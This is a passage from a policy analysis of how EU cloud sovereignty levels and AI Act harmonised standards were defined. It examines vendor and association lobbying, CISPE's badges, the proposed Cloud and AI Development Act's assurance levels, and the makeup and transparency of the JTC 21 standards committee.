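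The European Commission concluded after the tender that SEAL-4 was not realistic at present because Europe depends on foreign chips and other hardware. Any yes-or-no label that providers can earn must therefore leave out some dependencies, and whoever writes the label chooses which ones. CISPE's definition is based on ownership, jurisdiction and control of software, where its European members are strong.

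CISPE was also promoting labels of its own, which it announced in the same statement. In April 2026 it published the rules for two badges (CISPE, 2026). The "sovereign" badge requires ownership, control and legal jurisdiction within one defined area, such as the EU. The "resilient" badge is for services with non-sovereign elements, and CISPE says it gives control "comparable to that of a sovereign service". It requires providers to let customers manage their own encryption keys and move to another provider. S3NS would probably fail the sovereign badge, which requires a provider to build and patch its software without outside help, but it could apply for the resilient one. CISPE's position is therefore closer to the Commission's than the organic comparison suggests. Both accept that some foreign technology can be made safe enough to buy, but they disagree about whether to call the result sovereign.

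CISPE's members stand to gain from a stricter definition of "sovereign", which would exclude foreign-owned services. A committee of 14 European cloud and technology companies has the final say on CISPE's sovereignty rules, and hyperscalers have had no vote in the association since it changed its bylaws in February 2025. One of the 14, Clever Cloud, won a share of the tender under the framework that CISPE had attacked. Vendors have to commission an audit for each service they want badged, and CISPE charges extra for detailed advice from its AI checking tool. The badge is also worth more if the official measure is discredited. These interests don't make CISPE's objection wrong.

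### Where the criteria came from

The sources the Commission named include the trusted cloud referential of Cigref, an association of large French companies and public bodies that buy digital services, and the policy rules of Gaia-X. The Commission also drew on ENISA's certification work, EU laws on network security and financial resilience, and the French and German strategies for trusted clouds.

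Cigref represents customers, which is unusual for the source of a definition in this field. The Commission used the second version of its referential, from October 2022. In that version, Cigref (2022) included a section on the environmental footprint of cloud services, with targets that were not meant to exclude anyone. The Commission's environmental objective, which carries only 5% of the score, seems to derive from that section. Cigref's *Technical Specifications Booklet (TSB) to be integrated in a Request For Proposal*, a template for its members' own tenders, covers security, dependence on vendors, immunity from non-European laws and the environment, and includes a grid for marking suppliers' answers. EDF and Airbus led the work on it. They were also the only two signatories of the November 2023 letter for a stricter EU certificate that were clearly not vendors, so at least some large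 customers have consistently asked for protection from foreign law. Suppliers also contributed to the referential, since Cigref says that European users and suppliers amended the third version.

France and Germany launched Gaia-X to build a European data infrastructure, and the association then admitted Amazon, Microsoft and Google as members. Only organisations headquartered in Europe could be elected to its board, but members of any nationality could contribute to the technical work. Scaleway, a founding member, announced in November 2021 that it was leaving, according to the encyclopedia article *GAIA X*, and other participants doubted that the project was worth the effort. Scaleway later won one of the four sovereign cloud contracts.

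Gaia-X has US members, but its top grade is fairly strict. It has a basic conformity level and three labels. According to Deutsche Telekom's *Label Level 3*, the highest label requires that the service be located in Europe and that the provider guarantee protection against access from outside Europe, with European control as a key factor. The minimum for cybersecurity is the "High" level of ENISA's unfinished cloud scheme. Under Gaia-X's *Compliance Document Marketing Summary 2024* (2024), a service can earn Level 2 or Level 3 only if an outside assessment body attests to it. CISPE, the Commission's critic, calls Level 3 the "organic" benchmark that Europe already has. But Level 3 is the top of a graded scale, so both CISPE and the Commission could claim to follow Gaia-X. The Commission kept the idea of grades but dropped the outside assessor, and its officials then found that checking bidders'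 own declarations took a lot of work.

EuroStack, a campaign by European technology companies, published a proposal for a "Buy European" procurement law a few weeks before the framework appeared. Fermigier (2025), in *Comparing the European Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework with the EuroStack Proposal*, found a "striking convergence" between the two and an almost identical understanding of what sovereignty requires. This is the EuroStack side's claim about its own success, and the Commission does not name EuroStack among its sources. A few weeks is also very little time to copy a scheme of this size into a tender. Earlier schemes that influenced both, such as Gaia-X and the French rules, explain the similarity at least as well.

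### Was the definition bent?

The earlier text is hard to identify, because the framework was new and any changes before version 1.2.1 appear to have been made out of public view. A SEAL-2 minimum is loose compared with ENISA's draft of May 2023, which barred non-EU control at the top grade, but strict compared with the draft of March 2024, which asked providers only to disclose their legal exposure. Critics can therefore allege dilution by starting from the 2023 draft, or exclusion by starting from the 2024 one.

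CISPE's attack came after publication and did not change the tender. EuroStack's proposal came earlier but asked for a much broader law. The Commission's documents record no request from Google, Thales or Proximus for a minimum of SEAL-2 or for a low weight on law. The SEAL-2 minimum let the Proximus group in, and a SEAL-3 minimum would have shut it out, but most of the contracts went to European providers with their own technology. The Commission's wish for several suppliers and good technical quality is enough to explain the choice. On this evidence, neither the charge that the tender was diluted to favour Google nor the charge that it excluded others to favour European firms meets the Carpenter and Moss standard.

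After scoring the bids, the Commission suggested in its guidance that SEAL-4 be relaxed, at least temporarily, because current dependence on foreign chips and hardware puts the level out of reach. Some providers now at SEAL-3 could then advertise "full digital sovereignty" while running on imported processors. This would benefit European vendors and partly address CISPE's complaint, made about seven months earlier, that full EU control of hardware was unattainable. But officials who had just marked the bids could easily have reached the same view on their own, and they said publicly that an easier top level would help buyers tell apart providers that are more or less exposed to a hostile takeover. If the Commission does relax the level, it could avoid misleading buyers by renaming it as well.

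The larger risk is that other buyers will reuse the framework. The French government told Lachaud in January 2026 that the framework belonged to one tender and did not set policy for national purchasing, but the European Commission encourages all organisations, public and private, to use it. Giving law only a tenth of the score made sense here because the tender had other legal safeguards. A city or hospital that copies the weights without those safeguards will give foreign legal exposure too little weight. It can correct this by requiring SEAL-3 on the legal objective, since the guidance lets each buyer choose its own minimum.

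## The four assurance levels of the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

The sovereignty framework that the Commission wrote for its €180 million tender applied only to that tender. On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed a definition for public buyers in every member state as part of the Cloud and AI Development Act, which also covers data-centre permits, research and open-source software. The Act's part on "autonomy" would create four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services and require public bodies to use them when buying. A service would either reach a level or not, whereas the tender used a weighted score. The two highest levels would bring back the ban on non-EU control that ENISA deleted from the unfinished cloud certificate in 2024.

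### What each level requires

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the criteria for the four assurance levels. The criteria are cumulative, so a service that fails a lower level cannot hold a higher one.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-EU control of the provider | Yes | Yes, with safeguards | No, unless the Commission has admitted the country | No |
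| Staff | Support from outside the EU possible, under safeguards | In the EU | EU citizens in the EU | EU citizens in the EU |
| Non-EU software | No special rule | Yes, with code audits and an exit plan | Yes, with code audits and an exit plan | Only if no non-EU party controls its development |
| Cybersecurity | Current standards | "Substantial" certificate | "Substantial" certificate | "High" certificate |
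| Proof | Provider's own statement | Outside audit | Outside audit | Outside audit |

The US company with the Frankfurt data centre would have little trouble meeting level 1. It needs a legal establishment in the EU, and it must keep its equipment and its customers' data there unless the buyer asks for something else. The only test of foreign law concerns software flaws, so the CLOUD Act makes no difference at this level. A provider under foreign control must guarantee that its home country does not require companies to report flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has had such a rule since 2021 and the United States has no general equivalent, so level 1 excludes Chinese-controlled providers but admits American ones.

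At level 2, the company must show that its US parent cannot read customer data, interrupt the service or make the German subsidiary apply US sanctions. It must also list every software component, let auditors examine the source code of foreign components that affect security, and have a plan for moving to other software if a supplier fails.

Level 3 bars non-EU control of the provider, but the provider may still run American software. In a note on audit evidence, the Commission adds that joint ventures with non-EU companies "can qualify for this level". It does not name the level, but the text just before the note deals with foreign software at level 3. S3NS, the Thales and Google venture whose group reached only SEAL-2 in the tender, might therefore reach level 3, depending on what an auditor counts as control. Auditors must examine every shareholder with 5% or more, vetoes, and very long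 supply contracts that come with "structural links". A Google licence combined with Google's stake in the venture could fit that last description.

Level 4 rules out this route because it bars foreign companies from controlling the software's development. Mondaq's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans* reports that the Commission expects only about 1% of workloads to need this level.

The definition excludes hardware at every level, so a level 4 service can run on imported processors. It also excludes the AI itself at every level. Remote access to an AI system counts as a cloud service, but the Commission does not grade the system or its underlying model. From a service's recognition, a ministry would therefore learn who hosts its chatbot and under what law, but not who trained the model or could stop updating it.

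### Who must buy at which level

Within a year of the law entering into force, each member state would have to identify the public activities that help preserve public order, in fields such as health, energy, defence and justice, and assign each to level 2, 3 or 4. Buyers responsible for those activities could then choose only services recognised at one of these levels. The Commission would set the method and could overrule a government that chose an unsuitable level. If an activity had to move to another provider, the move could take no more than 12 months.

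All other public bodies would use level 1 services. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report written with Zuzanna Warso for the think tank Open Future, Irion (2026) puts level 1's share at about 70% of public-sector activities. If this figure and the 1% for level 4 have the same base, levels 2 and 3 would together cover roughly 29%. These figures are uncertain. The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of impact assessments, approved the plan in May 2026 but still asked for a better discussion of how representative the percentages were.

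A buyer may depart from the levels if no recognised service can do the job, if a similar tender in the past year drew no suitable bids, or if the cost would be disproportionate. Private companies in critical sectors may make the same assessment voluntarily, and the Commission could later make it compulsory for some of them. The proposal also favours European content in both AI systems and cloud services. In tenders for innovative products, buyers would have to give marks for technology developed or made in the EU, and the Commission suggests capping these marks at 15 points out of 120.

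### The provider's word and the auditor's

A provider applies for recognition in the country of its main establishment. For level 1, it submits its own statement of conformity, with evidence. The national authority has 60 days to examine the file, and the other member states then have 60 days to object. If the authority wants to go ahead despite an objection, the objecting country can refer the case to the Commission, whose decision is binding. Small and medium-sized companies do not have to apply for recognition at level 1, and their statements are valid across the EU without any authority's approval.

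For levels 2 to 4, the provider chooses and pays an auditor. Article 20 of the proposal limits the resulting conflict of interest. The fee may not depend on the result, and the auditor may not have audited the same provider under this law in the previous ten years. The auditor also may not have sold the provider related services in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to in the 12 months after it.

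Most of this wording comes from the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, so there is no reason to suspect that a cloud vendor wrote it. But the ten-year rule differs: the Digital Services Act stops an auditor from serving one client for more than ten consecutive years, while the cloud proposal, taken literally, stops an auditor from auditing the same provider twice within ten years. The proposal also requires a yearly review of each audit and lets the same auditor do it. A firm could therefore audit a provider once and then earn review fees from it for years, which undoes much of the rule's purpose. This may be a drafting mistake, as when the annexes cite Article 19 for a rule that is in Article 18.

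The choice of country matters too, because only the authority in the provider's home country can enforce the rules. The big US cloud companies run much of their European business from Ireland and Luxembourg, and Ireland signed the 2022 paper against sovereignty requirements in the cloud certificate. A stricter country can object before recognition, but after that it can only ask the home authority to investigate.

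### Levels that the Commission can move

The Commission could rewrite all four levels without a new law by adopting a delegated act, a rule made under a power that legislators have given it. It would have to review the criteria at least every 18 months. Parliament or the Council could reject a change within two months, or five if either extends the period. Either could also withdraw the power altogether, but they could not amend the text. Technology changes fast enough to justify some such power, but each review also gives vendors a new chance to lobby over an annex that few people outside the industry will read.

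The Commission could also exempt providers from chosen countries from the ban on foreign control at level 3. It would do this by an implementing act, on which a committee of member states votes. An "associated third country" would have to meet six conditions:

- The EU has formally accepted its protection of personal data as adequate.
- It has no powers over the provider that conflict with EU rules on government access to non-personal data.
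- It cannot make the provider disrupt a service, or apply sanctions that EU or national law does not accept.
- It does not obstruct the supply of up-to-date technology.
- Its market is open to European cloud services.
- It gives European providers equivalent access to its public contracts.

The United States would probably fail at least the second and third conditions because of the CLOUD Act and US sanctions laws. Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom are more plausible candidates, and the Commission discussed its plans with them before publishing. Irion and Warso still see a risk that the Commission will give way to geopolitical pressure. They want it to consult the public first and to publish its assessment of each condition, because the proposal requires it to publish only a list of countries.

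### Where the text is loose

CISPE, the association of European cloud providers that attacked the tender's scoring, was much happier with the proposal. In *Europe Takes a Tentative Step Towards Strategic Autonomy* (2026), it called the definition of level 3 robust but argued that nobody should describe levels 1 and 2 as sovereign, since almost any vendor could meet them. CISPE is right about the label, because a company at level 1 could truthfully advertise recognition under the EU's "cloud computing sovereignty framework" even though a foreign government may still be able to order its parent to hand over data. But it exaggerates how easy level 2 is to meet, since that level requires code audits and proof against interference. Reserving the word "sovereign" for levels 3 and 4 would benefit CISPE's members, as well as buyers who read only the label.

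Its objection about resale is more serious. The ban on foreign control covers a provider and its subcontractors, but the annex counts a company as a subcontractor only if it contracts directly with the provider and helps deliver the service. At levels 3 and 4, it must also be a company that may need access to classified or sensitive information. A European reseller could win a ministry's contract and run the service on machines it rents from the US company in Frankfurt. If the ministry's data are encrypted and the US company never needs to read them, the US company is arguably not a subcontractor, so the ban would not apply to it.

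The Commission's guidance on audit evidence partly closes this gap. Under the guidance, auditors should look for proof that outside companies that do not meet the conditions cannot read customer data, destroy them or make them unavailable. The US company could make the data unavailable by switching off its machines, so a careful auditor would reject the service. But the guidance is only "indicative", and another auditor might accept the service.

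The same mismatch between the criteria and the guidance affects Irion and Warso's complaint that level 2 leaves room for US hyperscalers. The criteria require safeguards that "prevent" foreign access. Under the guidance, a foreign-controlled provider must show that it is unable, "legally, technically and operationally", to comply with a foreign request. A US subsidiary could meet the technical part by leaving the encryption keys with the customer, but the legal part is close to impossible while American law binds its parent. Read strictly, the guidance would keep the hyperscalers out of level 2. It is unclear whether this passage applies there, however, because it also requires a country decision that exists only at level 3. Irion and Warso found a similar gap in the rule on training data. From level 2 upwards, foreign companies may not train AI on data that customers generate by using the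 service. The criterion does not explicitly cover everything that customers store there, although the guidance does mention customer-derived data. Moving these stricter passages from the guidance into the criteria would settle all three disputes, but vendors who prefer the looser reading have reason to resist this change.

### Public order and trade law

CCIA, a technology trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, published *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026) on the day of the proposal. EPRS notes that the groups calling the plan discriminatory are mostly from outside the EU. Irion and Warso make the opposite complaint, that the public-order threshold keeps most public services at level 1 without a proper assessment of their risks.

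Both complaints are about the same clause. The World Trade Organization's procurement agreement makes an exception for measures necessary to protect public order. American associations had cited the agreement against the ownership rule in the cloud certificate. The Commission relies on the exception, so it has to confine the higher levels to activities that affect public order. A looser threshold would satisfy Irion and Warso but weaken the EU's defence against CCIA's charge. The text would look much the same whether the Commission is obeying the law or avoiding a fight with Washington.

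Irion and Warso also warn that the framework could act as a ceiling. The Commission's introduction describes level 1 as a minimum, but the article tells bodies outside the public-order group to use services recognised at level 1. A city that wanted level 3 for its school records could therefore face a challenge from a losing bidder. Adding "at least" to the article would remove much of the doubt. The University of Amsterdam's *EU plan for cloud and AI falls short on digital autonomy* (2026) repeats the overall criticism, but it comes from researchers at Irion's own institute, so it is not independent support.

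Other industry groups have been less hostile. Connect Europe (2026), which represents telecoms operators, supports common criteria and wants sovereignty requirements that are "ambitious but proportionate". A very strict level 3 would hurt operators that sell services running on US software, as Orange does through Bleu and Proximus through S3NS. Eurosmart (2026), a digital-security association, wants regular reassessment of recognised services and admitted countries, because ownership and politics change. The firms that do the checking would earn more from these reassessments, but the reassessments would also address a weakness in the proposal, which mostly relies on providers to report changes between yearly reviews.

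Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have equal say over the act. In December 2025, the Council asked for common criteria that would address the reach of foreign laws. Members of Parliament want the act to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its own industry grow, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026). EPRS still listed the act as legislation in progress on 18 November 2026, so all of the wording above could still change.

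### CISPE's own certificate

In its June statement, the vendor association CISPE sought official status for its own definition. It wants member states to recognise and promote independently audited industry frameworks that meet or exceed the Commission's requirements, "such as CISPE's".

The first data-centre operators joined the scheme at the end of that month. CISPE's *Four European operators put digital sovereignty to the test* (2026) announced that ETIX, Phocea DC, Thésée Datacenter and Gigas had certified their own services. They may display a "Declared" badge for six months while they prepare for an independent audit, and a "Certified" badge if they pass. During those six months, the badge is based on the vendor's own claims, much like the level 1 statement that CISPE considers too weak to be called sovereign. A buyer who sees the badge on a website may not notice the difference between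 "Declared" and "Certified".

The scheme has merits. It assesses individual services, and CISPE wants detailed audit results to be public, which the Commission's proposal does not require. But CISPE oversees the framework, the rigour of the audits and the integrity of the label. The Commission's rules require auditors to be independent of the provider they audit, but they would not address the conflict of interest that arises when a scheme owner's members compete for the certificates. If governments recognised the scheme, they would need to control the criteria themselves, or CISPE's committee of vendors could change what "sovereign" means in public tenders.

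### "Sovereign AI" as a product

The levels grade the hosting of AI, whereas vendors sell "sovereign AI" as a whole. In February 2024, Nvidia, whose chips run most large AI models, published a widely quoted definition of sovereign AI as a nation's ability to produce AI with its "own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks". The definition doesn't specify who makes the chips, so a government could meet it by filling a national data centre with Nvidia processors, but would still need American export permission for the next delivery. In May 2024, Nvidia told investors it expected sovereign AI to bring in close to ten billion dollars within the year.

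OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025, offering to help governments build data centres on their own soil and adapt ChatGPT to local needs, in coordination with the US government. The data would stay in the country, but the model and the company behind it would remain American. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026, with EU companies and EU-based staff under a US parent. Microsoft expanded its sovereign range in June 2025. That same month, one of its French executives told a Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without France's consent.

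The Commission similarly writes in the proposal that such tailored versions do not solve the problems of foreign legal reach and possible disruption. Amazon's service should still pass level 1 and could qualify for level 2, depending on the auditor. OpenAI's model would get no grade. Neither the Commission's levels nor Nvidia's definition depends on who makes the chips. Europe's lack of home-made alternatives is enough to explain the Commission's choice, and nothing in its proposal points to a request from Nvidia.

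Governments have also adopted the phrase. Canada's budget of April 2024 announced a sovereign compute strategy to support Canadian-owned AI infrastructure located in Canada. Two months earlier, Canada's industry minister had signed a letter of intent with Nvidia about expanding the country's computing power. The letter documents contact between them, but there is no record that Canada borrowed the phrase from Nvidia, and Canada's explicit ownership condition goes further than Nvidia's wording. The British government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 uses "sovereign" for computing power that the public sector owns or allocates, even if a private company runs it. This meaning is narrower than Nvidia's, and the plan came out before OpenAI for Countries existed, so the British use of the word only parallels the vendors' use.

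### Who got what they asked for

The proposal is much closer to what European providers wanted than the certificate draft of March 2024, which required only disclosure. CISPE wrote that the Commission had "listened and reacted" to many of the sector's concerns, though a trade association has reason to overstate its success. The Commission consulted both sides, holding one roundtable with the heads of European cloud companies and another with the American Chamber of Commerce. It also received 436 responses to its public consultation and had more than 100 bilateral meetings.

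It is harder to tell when the criteria were worked out. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2026) shows that the board rejected the plan twice before approving it. In January 2026 the board found that the plan did not clearly define its "sovereign" measures. It rejected a second version, submitted in February, partly because key measures were still too vague to assess. Much of the detail that decides who qualifies may therefore have been added after the consultation closed in November 2025, but the board's opinions describe the drafts without reproducing the criteria.

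The four levels would benefit several groups of vendors. European companies with their own technology would gain a protected market at levels 3 and 4. US hyperscalers would keep access to level 1, which would cover most public activities, and could argue for access to level 2. Joint ventures with US suppliers may get into level 3. Each of these outcomes has a documented explanation besides lobbying. The Commission openly aims to raise the market share of European providers by 2035, so their gain does not by itself show that anyone diverted the rule from its purpose. Trade law explains why the public-order group is narrow. The omission of hardware is consistent with CISPE's complaint about the tender, but also with what officials learned from evaluating the bids.

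The evidence therefore does not meet the Carpenter and Moss standard, either for dilution in favour of the hyperscalers or for exclusion in favour of their European rivals. CISPE's request for recognition will be easier to judge, because it is public and dated, and the June 2026 proposal contains no clause on industry certification schemes. If the final law contains one, Parliament's amendments should show who added it.

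## Trustworthy AI in the standards for the EU AI Act

The Cloud and AI Development Act would grade the companies that host AI, not the AI itself. Since 2019, EU policy has used the word "trustworthy" for qualities of the system, such as accuracy, fairness and human control. The AI Act gave these ideas legal weight, and a committee with many vendors on it is working out the details.

### What the expert group meant

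In June 2018 the Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence with 52 members. They included employees of Google, IBM and SAP, academics, and representatives of consumer groups and trade unions. The chair was Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia. In its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of April 2019, the group defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set seven requirements:

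- human agency and oversight, so that people can understand a system and overrule it
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency, including telling people that they are dealing with an AI
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability, including audits and ways to put harm right

The guidelines were voluntary and came with a list of questions but no pass mark, so a company could decide for itself whether to call its product trustworthy.

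Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who sat in the group, described the drafting in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* on the day the guidelines were published. He and a machine-learning specialist from the online retailer Zalando were assigned to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Their candidates included lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. According to Metzinger, the chair gently asked whether the phrase "non-negotiable" could be removed. Industry representatives and members who wanted a "positive vision" then insisted on removing "red lines" too. The published guidelines list "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger counted only four ethicists among the 52 members and called the process ethics washing, though he also thought the result was the best text of its kind in the world.

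This is unusually direct evidence of dilution, because a participant describes the earlier wording, who objected to it and what replaced it. But it is the account of one man on the losing side, and he does not blame companies alone. Some of the dilution was later reversed. In June 2019 the same group recommended banning the mass scoring of individuals, and the AI Act now prohibits social scoring. The Act does not cover military systems, so the red line on weapons never became law.

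### From a word to a legal duty

The AI Act of 2024 turned several of the seven requirements into duties for providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps judges. The Act's wording is broad. A provider must reduce risks until it can judge the remaining risk "acceptable", and its training data must be "sufficiently representative". In her doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Gornet (2025) traces the law partly to the expert group and partly to data-protection and product-safety rules. She concludes that the law leaves many of the value choices to the last step, the technical standards.

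In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies for general and electrical products, to write harmonised standards for the Act, and it updated the request in 2025 to match the final law. It left out ETSI, a standards body that companies can join directly. *Bias baked in*, a study by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that officials thought US and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand in ETSI. If so, the Commission was trying to limit foreign vendors' influence by leaving ETSI out.

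JTC 21, a joint technical committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. As at ISO, national institutes send the experts, who draft by consensus. The committee's slides in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) list five main standards, on trustworthiness, risk management, quality management, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. Others deal with datasets, bias and computer vision.

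The national institutes then collect public comments on each finished draft and vote on it. Under the normal procedure they vote again on the revised text, and larger countries' votes count for more. Once the Commission has checked the standard against the Act and cited it, the presumption of conformity applies. Governments and the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

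The presumption of conformity matters a lot because most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance. Providers of biometric systems may do so only if they have followed harmonised standards or the specifications the Commission can issue in their place. Otherwise, they need an outside assessor.

Earlier harmonised standards dealt with matters such as the flammability of toys. The AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards for fundamental rights. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) warned that standards bodies seemed to lack the expertise and legitimacy to set such standards.

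### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory published its own count, which identified 143 people.

| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together accounted for 55% of the people counted. More than half of the company employees worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for US firms, so US companies' own staff made up about a tenth of everyone counted. Microsoft and IBM had four people each.

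The researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21, added people whom others had named as participants, and checked a few other online sources. They could not confirm every membership. The Commission told them that more than 200 experts had registered, so they had missed at least 57. If there were exactly 200 members, companies and consultancies would hold 39% of the seats if none of the missing people worked for them, and 68% if all of them did. Consultants have a business reason to mention their membership, which may have inflated their share, though the researchers saw no reason to suspect a bias in who advertises it.

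The European Commission has described the committee's membership in two ways. Its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) acknowledged that industry still supplied the majority of participants and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. By February 2026, in its reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission was citing a survey by the committee's own inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half. The difference may be due to how consultants were classified. If the 24 consultants in the Observatory's count had called themselves independent, companies would have only 38% of the seats, and both descriptions could fit the same committee. Outsiders cannot check this because the survey results are on an internal platform.

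The committee's secretariat did not answer the Observatory's request for a list of members. CEN and CENELEC later wrote a short statement for the Ombudsman's inquiry, in which they cited the public comment stage, a committee website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers, but gave no membership figures.

Headcounts also don't show how much work each member does. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the text. Another expert recalled that people from seven countries raised their hands to make much the same point, and later turned out to have the same manager. A company can do this legitimately by joining the national institute of every country where it has an office. Industry held 56% of the seats on the French national committee, 50% on the British one and 58% on the Dutch one, according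 to the Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025). Microsoft employees regularly headed the German, British and Irish delegations. A head of delegation has to present the position the national committee agreed, but can still influence how the committee reaches it.

The Observatory's interviewees were mostly critics, some spoke anonymously, and a campaign group selected them, so Gornet's interviews with JTC 21 experts are useful corroboration. She found that experts from large companies tend to work in teams, while academics and civil society experts struggle to find the time and money to take part. She also found that the Act's emphasis on ethics and rights confused the technical specialists.

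The EU already funds some seats to correct the imbalance. Four organisations receive regular grants to represent public or smaller interests in all kinds of standards work. The grants average about €1.65 million a year for Small Business Standards, €1.37 million for the consumer body ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental group ECOS and €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). In the AI work, ANEC has experts in every working group, ETUC leads the inclusiveness group, and Small Business Standards chairs the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Small Business Standards represents companies, however, some of which may sell AI. Only the national institutes can vote, so the funding helps these organisations during the drafting, where arguments count, but does little in the final ballot.

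### Two meanings of "risk"

CEN and CENELEC do not allow working drafts to circulate outside the standards bodies, so the clearest comparison an outsider can make is between the Act and the international text that some members wanted to import. The two differ most clearly on risk management.

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and providers must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. ISO's general definition of risk is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, and the objectives are those of the organisation that uses the standard.

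Suppose a vendor's software for ranking job applicants wrongly rejects 2% more applicants from one ethnic group than from others. Suppose also that it saves an employer €300,000 a year in recruiters' time, and the employer's lawyers expect €50,000 in claims. Under ISO's definition of risk, the employer could record a favourable overall effect on its objectives and keep using the software. Under the Act, the savings do not count. The vendor has to estimate how likely and how serious the harm to applicants is, reduce it as far as is technically feasible, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

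JTC 21 had strong reasons to start from international texts. CEN and CENELEC have agreements with ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, that give priority to international standards where these meet European needs. A single standard also saves money for vendors that sell in several markets. According to the Observatory, more than a third of the standards under development were highly similar to ISO/IEC ones. It found a named editor for seven of those international texts. Six of the seven editors represented companies, including two who represented Microsoft.

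The main dispute was over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. An expert who sat on both the European and the international committees told the Observatory that the United States and the largest technology companies pushed hard to use it for the Act's quality-management duty. The Microsoft employee who had edited ISO/IEC 42001 also edited the European text. JTC 21's chair at the time, Sebastian Hallensleben, objected that the international standard covers an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act covers products. The committee eventually agreed to go through the international standard line by line and depart from it where the Act required. The Commission then ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for this duty because it is based on a different idea of risk.

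This well-documented attempt at dilution failed. The Act provides the earlier text, and the wording that vendors favoured would have let more existing management systems pass. The evidence for who pushed for that wording is weaker, since it comes mainly from one anonymous expert, and the agreements with ISO and the IEC could explain part of the push. According to the Observatory, the dispute also delayed work on the quality-management standard by more than a year.

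Vague wording can also loosen a standard, and it is harder to trace. A standard on bias could set a maximum gap between groups, or it could only require the vendor to choose a limit and document it. Hallensleben said that many stakeholders prefer standards based on best practice to enforceable requirements. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who has long taken part in standards work, said that drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions, so a company can submit its existing internal policy as text for the standard.

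Gornet argues that, even without lobbying, standards bodies avoid hard value choices by keeping their texts general, so the standards end up repeating the ethics charters they were supposed to make precise. She sees this danger in the trustworthiness framework, the main standard for the Act. She would instead write standards for particular uses of AI, which would allow different limits on error for hiring software and medical devices.

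The Commission can resist vagueness when it assesses the standards. Its checklist requires a standard to leave no room for arbitrary choices and to contain tests that others can reproduce. In February 2025 about a dozen officials applied the checklist to all the drafts and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to disclose the experts' employers, require consultants to name their clients, publish the minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests.

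In September 2025 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, put 13 questions to the Commission in a letter titled *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The Commission had told the Observatory that it was not responsible for the content of standards or for how the standards bodies produced them. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with the case law. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice had held that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor their development in detail.

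In its February 2026 reply, the Commission accepted the duty to monitor, and seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers. But it refused most of the Observatory's requests. Although the Commission is supposed to ensure a fair balance of interests on the committee, it wrote that it does not know who employs the experts, because the committee's platform shows only which national institute appointed each one.

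The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21. Experts in those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and the Commission argued that this would keep out AI providers and their expertise. This is a good argument against excluding vendors. But it is a weak reason to keep them anonymous, because the rules require the declaration from people appointed in a personal capacity and let companies take part as openly identified members. JTC 21 could do the same, although CEN and CENELEC would have to change their code of conduct, which protects participants' identities and affiliations.

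The argument about documents relied on a newer judgment, from March 2024, in which the Court ruled for two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know. They had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure because such standards form part of EU law. CEN and CENELEC's members usually sell their standards, so the ruling affects their income as well as public access. Once the Commission cites an AI standard, people who think a system has treated them unfairly should be able to get the text for free.

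The Commission reads the ruling narrowly. It argues that a draft has no legal effect before citation, so the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, and that disclosing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. In a second letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (April 2026), Anjinho noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. On the Commission's reading, the public gets free access only after the drafters have made their choices. Until then, outsiders have to rely on the public comment stage, where they can see the draft text but not the names of the people who shaped it.

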